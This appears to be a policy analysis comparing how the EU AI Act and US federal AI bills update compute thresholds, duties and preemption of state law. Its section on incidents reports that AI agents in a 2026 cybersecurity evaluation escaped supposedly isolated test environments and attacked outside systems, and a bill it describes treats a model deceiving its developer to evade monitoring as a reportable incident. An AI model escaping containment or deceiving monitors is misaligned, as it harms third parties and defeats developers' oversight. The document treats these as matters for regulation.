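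The assessments can adapt more quickly. An auditor must report at least every six months. If the auditor concludes that a model has developed unexpected capabilities that invalidate an earlier finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

Large developers below the top tier would have a simpler yearly audit. It would cover only whether the company had followed its own framework, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence, so the rule on obsolete methods wouldn't apply.

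Industry representatives want more detail about the standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said at a discussion on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but they would take years to write and would themselves need updating. The licensing system in the FRONTIER Act partly avoids these problems.

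### State laws displaced with no end date

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing information about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification relating to those risks;
- reporting safety incidents to a government body.

The section defines these areas, sets out the restriction, lists the powers that states keep, and defines an AI developer. Neither the section nor the rest of the bill sets an expiry date. The restriction applies even if the under secretary hasn't issued the federal rules on time or kept them up to date.

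States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, but they couldn't enforce stricter state rules in the three areas.

The word "new" could refer only to obligations that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave California's SB 53 in force. But the sponsors clearly intend it to cover SB 53 too, because Rep. Trahan's office names that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets. Section 9 has no delayed start, so California's framework requirement would presumably stop applying as soon as the bill became law, up to a year before the federal requirement began.

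The bill's effect on state rules for models below the compute threshold is uneven. The restrictions on disclosure and audits concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as coming only from frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still require audits for smaller models. The restriction on incident reporting is wider, covering safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any size, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A developer of a dangerous smaller model might therefore not have to report an escape or a theft of its weights to anyone. A court could read the restriction more narrowly, since its heading refers to "frontier AI", but Congress would do better to fix the wording.

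Each increase in the federal threshold would move more models into that gap. If the under secretary raised it to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would leave the federal reporting system, and states might be unable to include it in theirs.

### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

The June draft would restrict states more broadly, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the restriction. The restriction covers state laws on AI model "development", which the draft defines as what a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

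The draft would displace some laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, these include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't displace the training data law, since that law isn't about catastrophic risk.

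The three-year limit applies to much more than preemption.

| Part of the June draft | What happens after three years |
|---|---|
| Restriction on state laws | Ends |
| Developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Duties end |
| Audits by licensed organisations | Duty ends |
| Authorities of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that would run the system | End |
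| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Stays |
| Sharing of cybersecurity information between companies | Continues until 2035 |

The whistleblower protection would continue, but it would be weaker because it covers employees who report violations of federal AI law, and less of that law would remain.

If the president had signed the draft on 1 March 2027, large developers would have needed their first licensed audits by 1 March 2028 and new ones every six months after that. All these duties would have ended on 1 March 2030. Congress would have had at most two years of audit results when it decided on renewal, and probably closer to one, because negotiations would have had to start well before the deadline.

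According to the Future of Privacy Forum, CAISI's director would also have had to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2028, whether to update key definitions. The director could presumably have recommended stricter definitions as well as looser ones. Within seven weeks, the sponsors had replaced this advisory duty with the FRONTIER Act's binding power to change the thresholds in only one direction.

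The July bill also fixed some weaknesses in the June draft. It added a category of serious incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. It also cut the general deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Drafters can clearly update a bill quickly before it becomes law, but how to update it afterwards is a harder question.

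#### Would a sunset force an update?

Like the EU's first roaming law, a federal law with a sunset clause would expire entirely unless legislators renewed it. AI companies would want Congress to renew the restriction on states, while safety advocates would want it to renew the audits and incident reports. Each side would therefore have something to trade, which is a good basis for revising the rules.

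If Congress deadlocks, the federal safety duties could disappear while the states are unprepared to take over. Courts generally treat a displaced state law as unenforceable rather than repealed, so California could probably enforce its law again. But the draft also bars states from "continuing in effect" any such law, and companies would have an incentive to argue that a state must pass its law again. State agencies might also have disbanded their enforcement teams.

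One of the draft's provisions shows how badly Congress can handle an expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists an extension of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The law has broad support, but Congress let its information-sharing provisions lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived them about six weeks later with a short extension. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped hold up a long-term renewal.

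A safer design would let the restriction on states expire while the federal duties continued. Developers would then have the strongest reason to seek renewal, and a deadlock in Congress wouldn't remove the only rules in force. Developers would probably oppose this design because they would still have federal duties after losing their protection from state rules.

### Supporters and critics

Obernolte said the sponsors had released the draft to hear from experts and the public before introducing a bill. Trahan said the draft would establish "real accountability" for the most powerful systems without "smothering American innovation". The technology industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets.

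DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Roll Call quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify blocking state safeguards.

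Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, considers even a temporary restriction too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said at the December discussion. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest training runs would become 125 times as large in that time. Keith attributes the three-year provision to a "Frontier AI Act", but the FRONTIER Act has no such limit, so Fiefia's criticism fits the June draft. It applies more strongly to the July bill, which would never return these powers to the states.

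Fiefia would accept federal control of catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act mostly divides the subjects this way, so its narrower scope addresses part of the complaint, but not the part about time. Fiefia has also proposed a Utah bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Section 9 would probably block those requirements for the most advanced models.

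Schruers argued that companies need one standard across all 50 states, and warned that states could define AI products differently. Such differences can be especially expensive for small businesses, although the state frontier laws mostly affect large ones.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested instead that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between federal and state rules. Companies would have a common standard in most cases, and states could still add requirements when a new risk appeared. This seems better suited to a fast-changing technology than a permanent restriction on states, but companies would be less certain about what the next state might add.

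### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments every year and recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the yearly recommendations in the June federal draft to this requirement.

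SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". California's definition is therefore meant to follow the leading models, as the EU's is, while the FRONTIER Act refers to a level of harm. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check the figures.

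The department can recommend a higher or lower threshold, or a different measure, but it can't make the change itself, and the legislature doesn't have to respond. If the legislature agreed with a recommendation from January 2027, it could pass a bill by the autumn, and the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. That would be faster than an average EU law but slower than an EU delegated act is supposed to be.

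| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the definitions or thresholds | California's Department of Technology | The under secretary |
| How often | Every year | At least every two years |
| What can change | Three definitions | Compute, revenue and spending amounts |
| Direction | Either | Up only |
| Who makes the change | The legislature | The under secretary |

California's approach suits changes that need a political decision, such as replacing compute with another measure. It is slow for routine adjustments, which an official with binding power could make faster. Congress could combine the two by letting the under secretary raise the thresholds and requiring recommendations to Congress on everything else.

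New York instead delegated rulemaking directly to an office under the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would largely end both experiments before either had produced much evidence.

### Other federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a temporary programme in which the Department of Energy tests advanced AI systems, again defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system and could face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Within about a year, the department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, drawing on what it had learned from the tests. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

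This gives Congress evidence before it settles the details, and seven years is a more realistic trial period than three. But the department would have to submit its plan after less than a year of testing. The plan would also have no legal effect until Congress acted on it, so the bill would depend on Congress just as the EU's scheduled reviews depend on the Commission.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from September 2025, would let companies ask for a two-year waiver from federal rules that get in the way of new AI products, with renewals for up to ten years in total. The White House's science office would use the results to recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal. Regulators can learn a lot from what happens without a rule, but the Act is designed to remove requirements, so it wouldn't help if the existing rules missed a new danger.

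In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI rules. The ban was originally to last ten years, but negotiators had shortened it to five before it failed, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. It would have expired at the end of its term, with no federal safety duties in the meantime. Supporters of preemption have also proposed a three-year term, and the FRONTIER Act proposes preemption with no time limit, though over a much narrower subject.

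Some of the most careful updating devices are in the workforce part of the June draft. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect, choose again every two years, and publish yearly forecasts of employment in them two, four and eight years ahead. It would have to score its forecasts for accuracy and keep a public archive of the forecasts and scores. Rep. Trahan's office also describes a prize competition every six months for short-term forecasts on subjects including AI models' performance on benchmarks.

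Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act applies this idea to the compute threshold, where it would fit well. The under secretary would publish a forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations and which capabilities smaller models will reach, then explain two years later why the forecast was right or wrong. That would make it harder to publish the same reasons for inaction every time.

### Where the proposals stand

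Congress has not enacted any of these proposals as of 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Main updating device | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yearly and two-yearly reviews; thresholds that can only rise | Referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year sunset; yearly recommendations | Discussion draft of June 2026, not known to have reached formal introduction |
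| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Test programme, plan for permanent oversight, seven-year sunset | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act | Temporary waivers and recommendations for repeal | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Bill under negotiation by a group of senators | Not public | No text by September 2026 |

According to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. The page listed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act since then.

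Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The House could in theory still attach the FRONTIER Act to a larger year-end bill. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it will get a new number and start again in committee. They could then change the bill to let the compute threshold be raised or lowered, and decide whether the restriction on states should ever end.

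## How the EU and US devices would handle the same three changes

The AI Act has better devices for changing which models it covers, while the FRONTIER Act would have better ones for changing what developers must do. The Great American AI Act would leave most changes to Congress, and its main duties would end after three years unless Congress acted. These differences come partly from drafting choices and partly from constitutional rules on how far legislators can delegate power and how they can take it back.

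### Who can block an update

Either the European Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act, but Congress can't reserve a similar right for itself. Many US statutes once contained a "legislative veto", which often let a single house of Congress cancel an official's decision. The Supreme Court ruled against the device in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the US after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives alone had voted to reverse that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

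Congress now relies on the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to overturn agency rules. Agencies must send Congress their new rules, and both houses can pass a resolution of disapproval. A minority of senators can block most bills but not this resolution. The president must sign it, however, or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. Presidents seldom sign resolutions against their own officials' rules, so Congress mostly uses the Act just after a new president takes office. Congress overturned one rule under the Act before 2017, and then 16 in 2017 and 2018.

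Congressional disapproval is rarer than an EU objection but has a more lasting effect, because the agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If Parliament rejected a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the Commission could propose 5 × 10^25 instead, whereas if Congress rejected an increase to 10^27, the under secretary would have to guess how different the next rule had to be.

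### What courts would check

EU judges would ask whether a delegated act changed an essential element of the AI Act. US judges let Congress delegate much more important choices, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court kept this lenient test in 2025, in a case about telephone and internet subsidies. The FRONTIER Act could therefore let an official write binding minimum requirements for safety frameworks. EU legislators could hardly have let the Commission rewrite the four upper-tier duties by delegated act.

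American courts, however, now interpret delegations more strictly. For forty years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted, as the FRONTIER Act does with its instruction to update the framework rules as "necessary or appropriate". Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring companies to isolate AI agents during tests, because frameworks must already cover serious incidents and internal use, but they would probably strike down a rule that used the same power to cap the size of training runs.

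Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the June draft doesn't clearly require a company to fix safety measures that an auditor finds inadequate. Officials could try to impose that duty through their general rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that courts would uphold such a rule and wants Congress to write the duty into the statute.

Time limits for lawsuits also differ. A company or government generally has about two months to ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act. The usual limit for challenging a US rule is six years, and the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that the period starts only when the rule first harms the person suing. A company founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a framework rule from 2028.

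### When an authority does nothing

Under Article 265 of the EU Treaty, a member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but winning may not bring quick action. After Sweden won the hormone-disruptor case in December 2015, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria for biocides. The General Court could declare that the Commission had broken the law, but it couldn't write the criteria or set a timetable. Companies and campaign groups are even less likely to succeed, since they can sue only if an institution has failed to address a binding act to them. A change to the 10^25 threshold would apply to everyone, so a lawsuit by them over it would almost certainly fail.

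Under section 706(1) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts must "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 2004 the Supreme Court limited this to specific steps that the law requires an agency to take. The FRONTIER Act contains several such steps, including the framework rules due within 180 days and the threshold decision that the under secretary must publish every two years. Judges can also set a timetable. In 2017, eight years after the Environmental Protection Agency had agreed to act on lead-paint standards, a federal appeals court gave it 90 days to propose new ones and a further year to finish them.

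A US court still couldn't tell the under secretary what to decide, and whoever sued would have to show a concrete injury. If the under secretary failed to make a threshold decision, a safety group might show injury by arguing that it had been denied information the law entitled it to. Voters won on that argument in 1998 when they sought a lobbying group's campaign-finance records. The argument would be weaker for the yearly review of the framework rules, because the under secretary doesn't have to publish the result.

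The US also lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. Courts can review a refusal but seldom overturn one. The closest EU equivalent, the citizens' initiative, needs a million signatures.

### National governments face a ceiling too

Preemption is an issue in the EU as well as the US. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly allows it. The exceptions are narrow. For example, member states may give workers more protection when employers use AI, and may further restrict remote biometric identification. Italy's 2025 national AI law specifies that it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act.

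The preamble mentions AI systems but not models, so a national government could argue that it may add duties for model providers. That argument would probably fail, because Chapter V already regulates the same companies in detail and only the Commission enforces it. The EU Treaty lets a country adopt a stricter rule based on new scientific evidence, but only to protect the environment or the working environment from a problem specific to that country. A national rule on dangerous AI models is unlikely to meet those conditions.

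An outdated AI Act would therefore stop France from adding safety duties, much as an outdated FRONTIER Act would stop California. But France has more ways to respond. It votes in the Council, while California's government has no vote in Congress. France can also sue the Commission, and with Spain it put the ban on sexual deepfakes into the Omnibus negotiations.

However, the EU has given up a way of learning that the US still has. Hung argues that states test legal responses to new problems. Illinois was able to require outside audits after California had dropped them, and other legislatures will be able to see how that works. No EU country could have tried the same with model providers. Bullock worries less about losing the state laws that Congress would displace now than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when risks may be harder to deny.

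The three cases below show the effect of these rules. The dates assume that the president signs each US text on 1 March 2027.

### A small model with a dangerous capability

Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the US one, turns out to give real help with making a biological weapon.

In the EU, the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. A few months seems realistic for a designation, though nobody has tried it.

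To meet the legal test, the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models, which is difficult if the model is dangerous in biology but mediocre at everything else. The Commission could argue that the potential harm makes the impact equivalent, but the provider would have reasonable grounds for appeal. Adding dangerous capabilities to the criteria in Annex XIII first would be safer, but would take about as long as changing the threshold. If the Commission did nothing, the provider would have no duty under Article 55 to test for the danger, reduce it or report incidents.

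The under secretary couldn't bring the model under the FRONTIER Act. A small model from OpenAI or Google would be excluded just like one from a start-up, because a safety framework only has to cover the developer's frontier models.

The US bill is stricter about modified models. The House text counts the operations used in both the original training and later fine-tuning. If a company spent 5 × 10^24 operations modifying a model that had already taken more than 10^26, the result would be a frontier model. In the EU, the same modification would be far below the one-third limit, and a company modifying another provider's model would normally have no provider duties.

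The US government might still find another way to act. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, without due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. The developer would get a hearing, and each order would expire unless the government renewed or replaced it. But these limits would apply only to frontier models, so officials could still use ad hoc measures against a model below 10^26 operations.

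The June draft would at least help the government find the model. It would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and CAISI would evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It also contains a voluntary testing programme for the makers of foundation models, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. CAISI's director could recommend a lower threshold from January 2028, but only Congress could adopt it. If Congress did not adopt it, states could regulate the development of such models again from 1 March 2030.

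### A hundred unremarkable models above the threshold

Suppose a hundred models exceed the compute threshold, and none is close to the frontier or especially dangerous. Forecasts for both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds suggest that something like this will happen within a few years.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act was written to solve this problem. The Commission could raise the threshold by delegated act, probably within five to eight months of publishing a draft. A hundred models well behind the leaders would be good evidence that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art. If Parliament or the Council objected, the old threshold would remain, and the Commission could try a smaller increase.

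Without a new threshold, each provider would have to argue for an exception. The Commission's evaluation unit reportedly had 36 staff in July 2026, so a hundred cases would mean almost three per person, on top of supervising the models that do need supervision. Providers would have to meet the upper-tier duties while they waited for a decision. Leaving the threshold unchanged would therefore waste the companies' and the regulator's effort, but it would not create a gap in safety.

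Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could also raise the threshold, but more slowly. If the office proposed a rule on 1 March 2028 and finished it on 1 November, the new threshold could take effect no earlier than 30 April 2029, 14 months after the proposal. Eight months from proposal to final rule would be fairly quick for a contested regulation. Even if the two-yearly review found an increase warranted, the bill says only that the under secretary "may" make one. A company could ask a court to enforce the separate instruction to set thresholds at the best level, but the outcome would be uncertain.

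Delay would do less harm in the US than in the EU, because small companies would have only the lowest tier's light duties. A mistaken increase, however, would do more harm in the US, because the under secretary might not be able to reverse it and states couldn't fully replace the lost duties.

The June draft would avoid part of the problem because even its lightest duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. If the hundred models came from start-ups below that threshold, no one would have to do anything. If they came from large companies, only Congress could exclude them. If Congress did not, the duties would continue until 1 March 2030 and then end for every model, including the dangerous ones.

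### Agents that leave their test environments

The 2026 incidents are a real example of a new risk that may need a new duty. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, AI companies had disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

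A sensible new duty would require companies to isolate agents properly during tests and report any escape within days, whether or not they release the model.

#### The dispute over the EU research exemption

Article 55 of the AI Act already covers much of this. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks, including those from development, and to report serious incidents. Without a change to the Act, the Commission could explain in guidelines what these duties mean for testing, and signatories could add details to the Code of Practice.

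The difficulty is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption meant the Act did not cover such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

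The Act's text more plainly supports the companies' reading. The Commission can point to Article 55's reference to development, which would mean little if the obligations never applied before release. The Act's preamble supports both readings in consecutive sentences. The first says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the second excludes models that a company uses only for research before release.

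Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An unplanned escape from a closed test hardly fits that definition, even if the agents go on to attack a real company.

The Commission's best argument may come from its own guidelines, which treat every version built from the same large training run as the same model. If a company has already released one version in the EU, an unreleased version from the same run is arguably on the market too, so the exemption would no longer apply. The rule could therefore hurt companies here, even though it helped them in 2025 by extending the grace period for older models. It wouldn't cover a model from a new training run.

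Even if the companies' reading is right, the exemption mostly postpones the duties. A provider that later releases the model in the EU has to comply from then on, and its risk assessment would have to address what happened in the tests. A company that kept the model for its own use might never have to comply.

If the Commission opens proceedings and wins in court, the Act will cover a new risk without any change to its wording. That could take several years, including appeals. If the Commission loses, only Parliament and the Council can narrow the exemption, which would take about 20 months at the average pace or eight months at the pace of the Omnibus.

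#### The same incidents under the US texts

The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute because it covers internal use explicitly. Loss of control over a frontier model would be a reportable incident even if nobody suffered harm, so OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to send the under secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The definition requires a model to be "used in interstate or foreign commerce", but US courts read that phrase very broadly, so a developer would probably struggle to argue that it excludes a model still under test.

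The under secretary could then add isolation requirements to the framework rules. Notice and comment would probably take most of a year. Agencies can skip it when they have good cause, such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly.

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model, but only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order could follow for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. A break-in at a software platform would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, unless the evidence suggested that the next one could be far worse.

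The June draft is less certain to cover these changes. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 15 days, and the Commerce Department could regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks, Bullock reports. To require developers to isolate agents, officials would have to argue that isolation is a matter of a framework's quality, which stretches the draft's wording more than the same rule would stretch the FRONTIER Act's. States could not fill the gap before March 2030, because the draft would bar them from regulating "development", which it defines to include evaluating a model before release.

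In reality, neither text was law in 2026, and the American response was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The voluntary measures came quickly, but the companies could also abandon them quickly.

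Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general state laws that don't target AI developers, so a claim based on such a law might survive. But the bill would also stop states from enforcing an "order" that imposes new audit duties related to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would surely argue that Florida was seeking such an order.

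#### A new risk that isn't catastrophic

The results would differ for large-scale political manipulation, which the EU definition of systemic risk covers and the American definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. In the EU, providers in the upper tier would have to assess it at once. The FRONTIER Act's framework rules cover only catastrophic risk, and the under secretary couldn't extend them. States could probably require disclosures about manipulation, because the bill's restrictions on state disclosure and audit requirements also cover only catastrophic risk. Under the June draft, states couldn't do so if the requirement concerned how a company develops a model. The FRONTIER Act's narrow subject is an advantage here because it leaves states mostly free to make updates that the federal government can't.

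### The cases side by side

| Change and law | Who can act, and how | Likely time | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small dangerous model** | | | |
| AI Act | The Commission designates it | A few months | Lower-tier duties only |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress amends the law | No timetable | No duties under the act |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI's director recommends a change; Congress decides | After January 2028 | No duties; states can act from March 2030 |
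| **A hundred modest models** | | | |
| AI Act | The Commission raises the threshold | 5 to 8 months from draft | All carry the upper-tier duties |
| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary raises the threshold | About 14 months from proposal | All remain covered, mostly by light duties |
| Great American AI Act | Congress amends the law | No timetable | Duties end in March 2030 |
| **Agents escaping from tests** | | | |
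| AI Act | The Commission interprets Article 55, or legislators narrow the exemption | Months for guidelines; 8 to 20 months for a law | Duties before release stay in dispute |
| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary revises the framework rules | Up to a year | Incident reports continue under the old rules |
| Great American AI Act | The Commerce Department writes rules, if courts accept its authority | About a year | Duties and the limit on states end in March 2030 |

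### Are the EU's devices more flexible?

To change which models are covered, the Commission can move the threshold up or down, and it can also bring in a single model. The under secretary can only raise a number. The Commission can correct a mistake by adopting another delegated act.

The FRONTIER Act is more flexible about duties, because an official could add binding requirements without returning to Congress. The EU partly makes up for this with the general wording of Article 55, which covered manipulation and loss of control without an amendment. But companies can dispute what general wording means, as the argument over the research exemption shows, and the dispute may not be settled until years after the incident.

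Flexibility also depends on who holds the power. Bullock points out that the June draft would rely on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A later administration could also use the rulemaking power to weaken the framework rules. The Commission is further from elections, and it can't change the four upper-tier duties that EU legislators set, which protects them from a hostile official but also prevents a willing one from improving them. The Commission hasn't yet used its delegated powers over general-purpose AI, so their flexibility is untested.

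### Does a sunset work better than a discretionary power?

The EU's record makes the case for a sunset look strong. The Commission has been slow with the threshold review, while lawmakers passed the Omnibus in under eight months because of the August 2026 deadline. Representative Erin Houchin said the June draft "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. She didn't mention the three-year limit, but it is the part of the draft most likely to keep Congress engaged.

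Sunset clauses in American surveillance law have led to reform, to extension of the old rules and to powers lapsing. In 2012 Congress extended a foreign surveillance law for five years without amending it. In 2015 several powers under the Patriot Act expired, and within two days Congress restored them while ending the government's bulk collection of telephone records. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on renewing some of the restored powers, and they lapsed.

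Bullock warns that the June draft could keep an inadequate 2026 framework in place indefinitely, despite its three-year limit. The warning is plausible if Congress finds it easier to extend a law than to improve one.

A sunset also comes at the wrong time for most of the changes considered here. If the small dangerous model appeared in June 2027, the deadline would be almost three years away, and when it arrived Congress would have to reconsider audits, incident reports and state powers along with the threshold. A sunset suits the bargain over who should regulate AI, which does need to be reopened occasionally, but it is a poor way to keep the threshold up to date.

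A regular deadline for deciding whether to change the threshold seems better than a sunset clause or an open-ended power to change it. LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warns that, without it, a law may soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind. The FRONTIER Act requires a threshold review every two years, while Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act sets no deadline.
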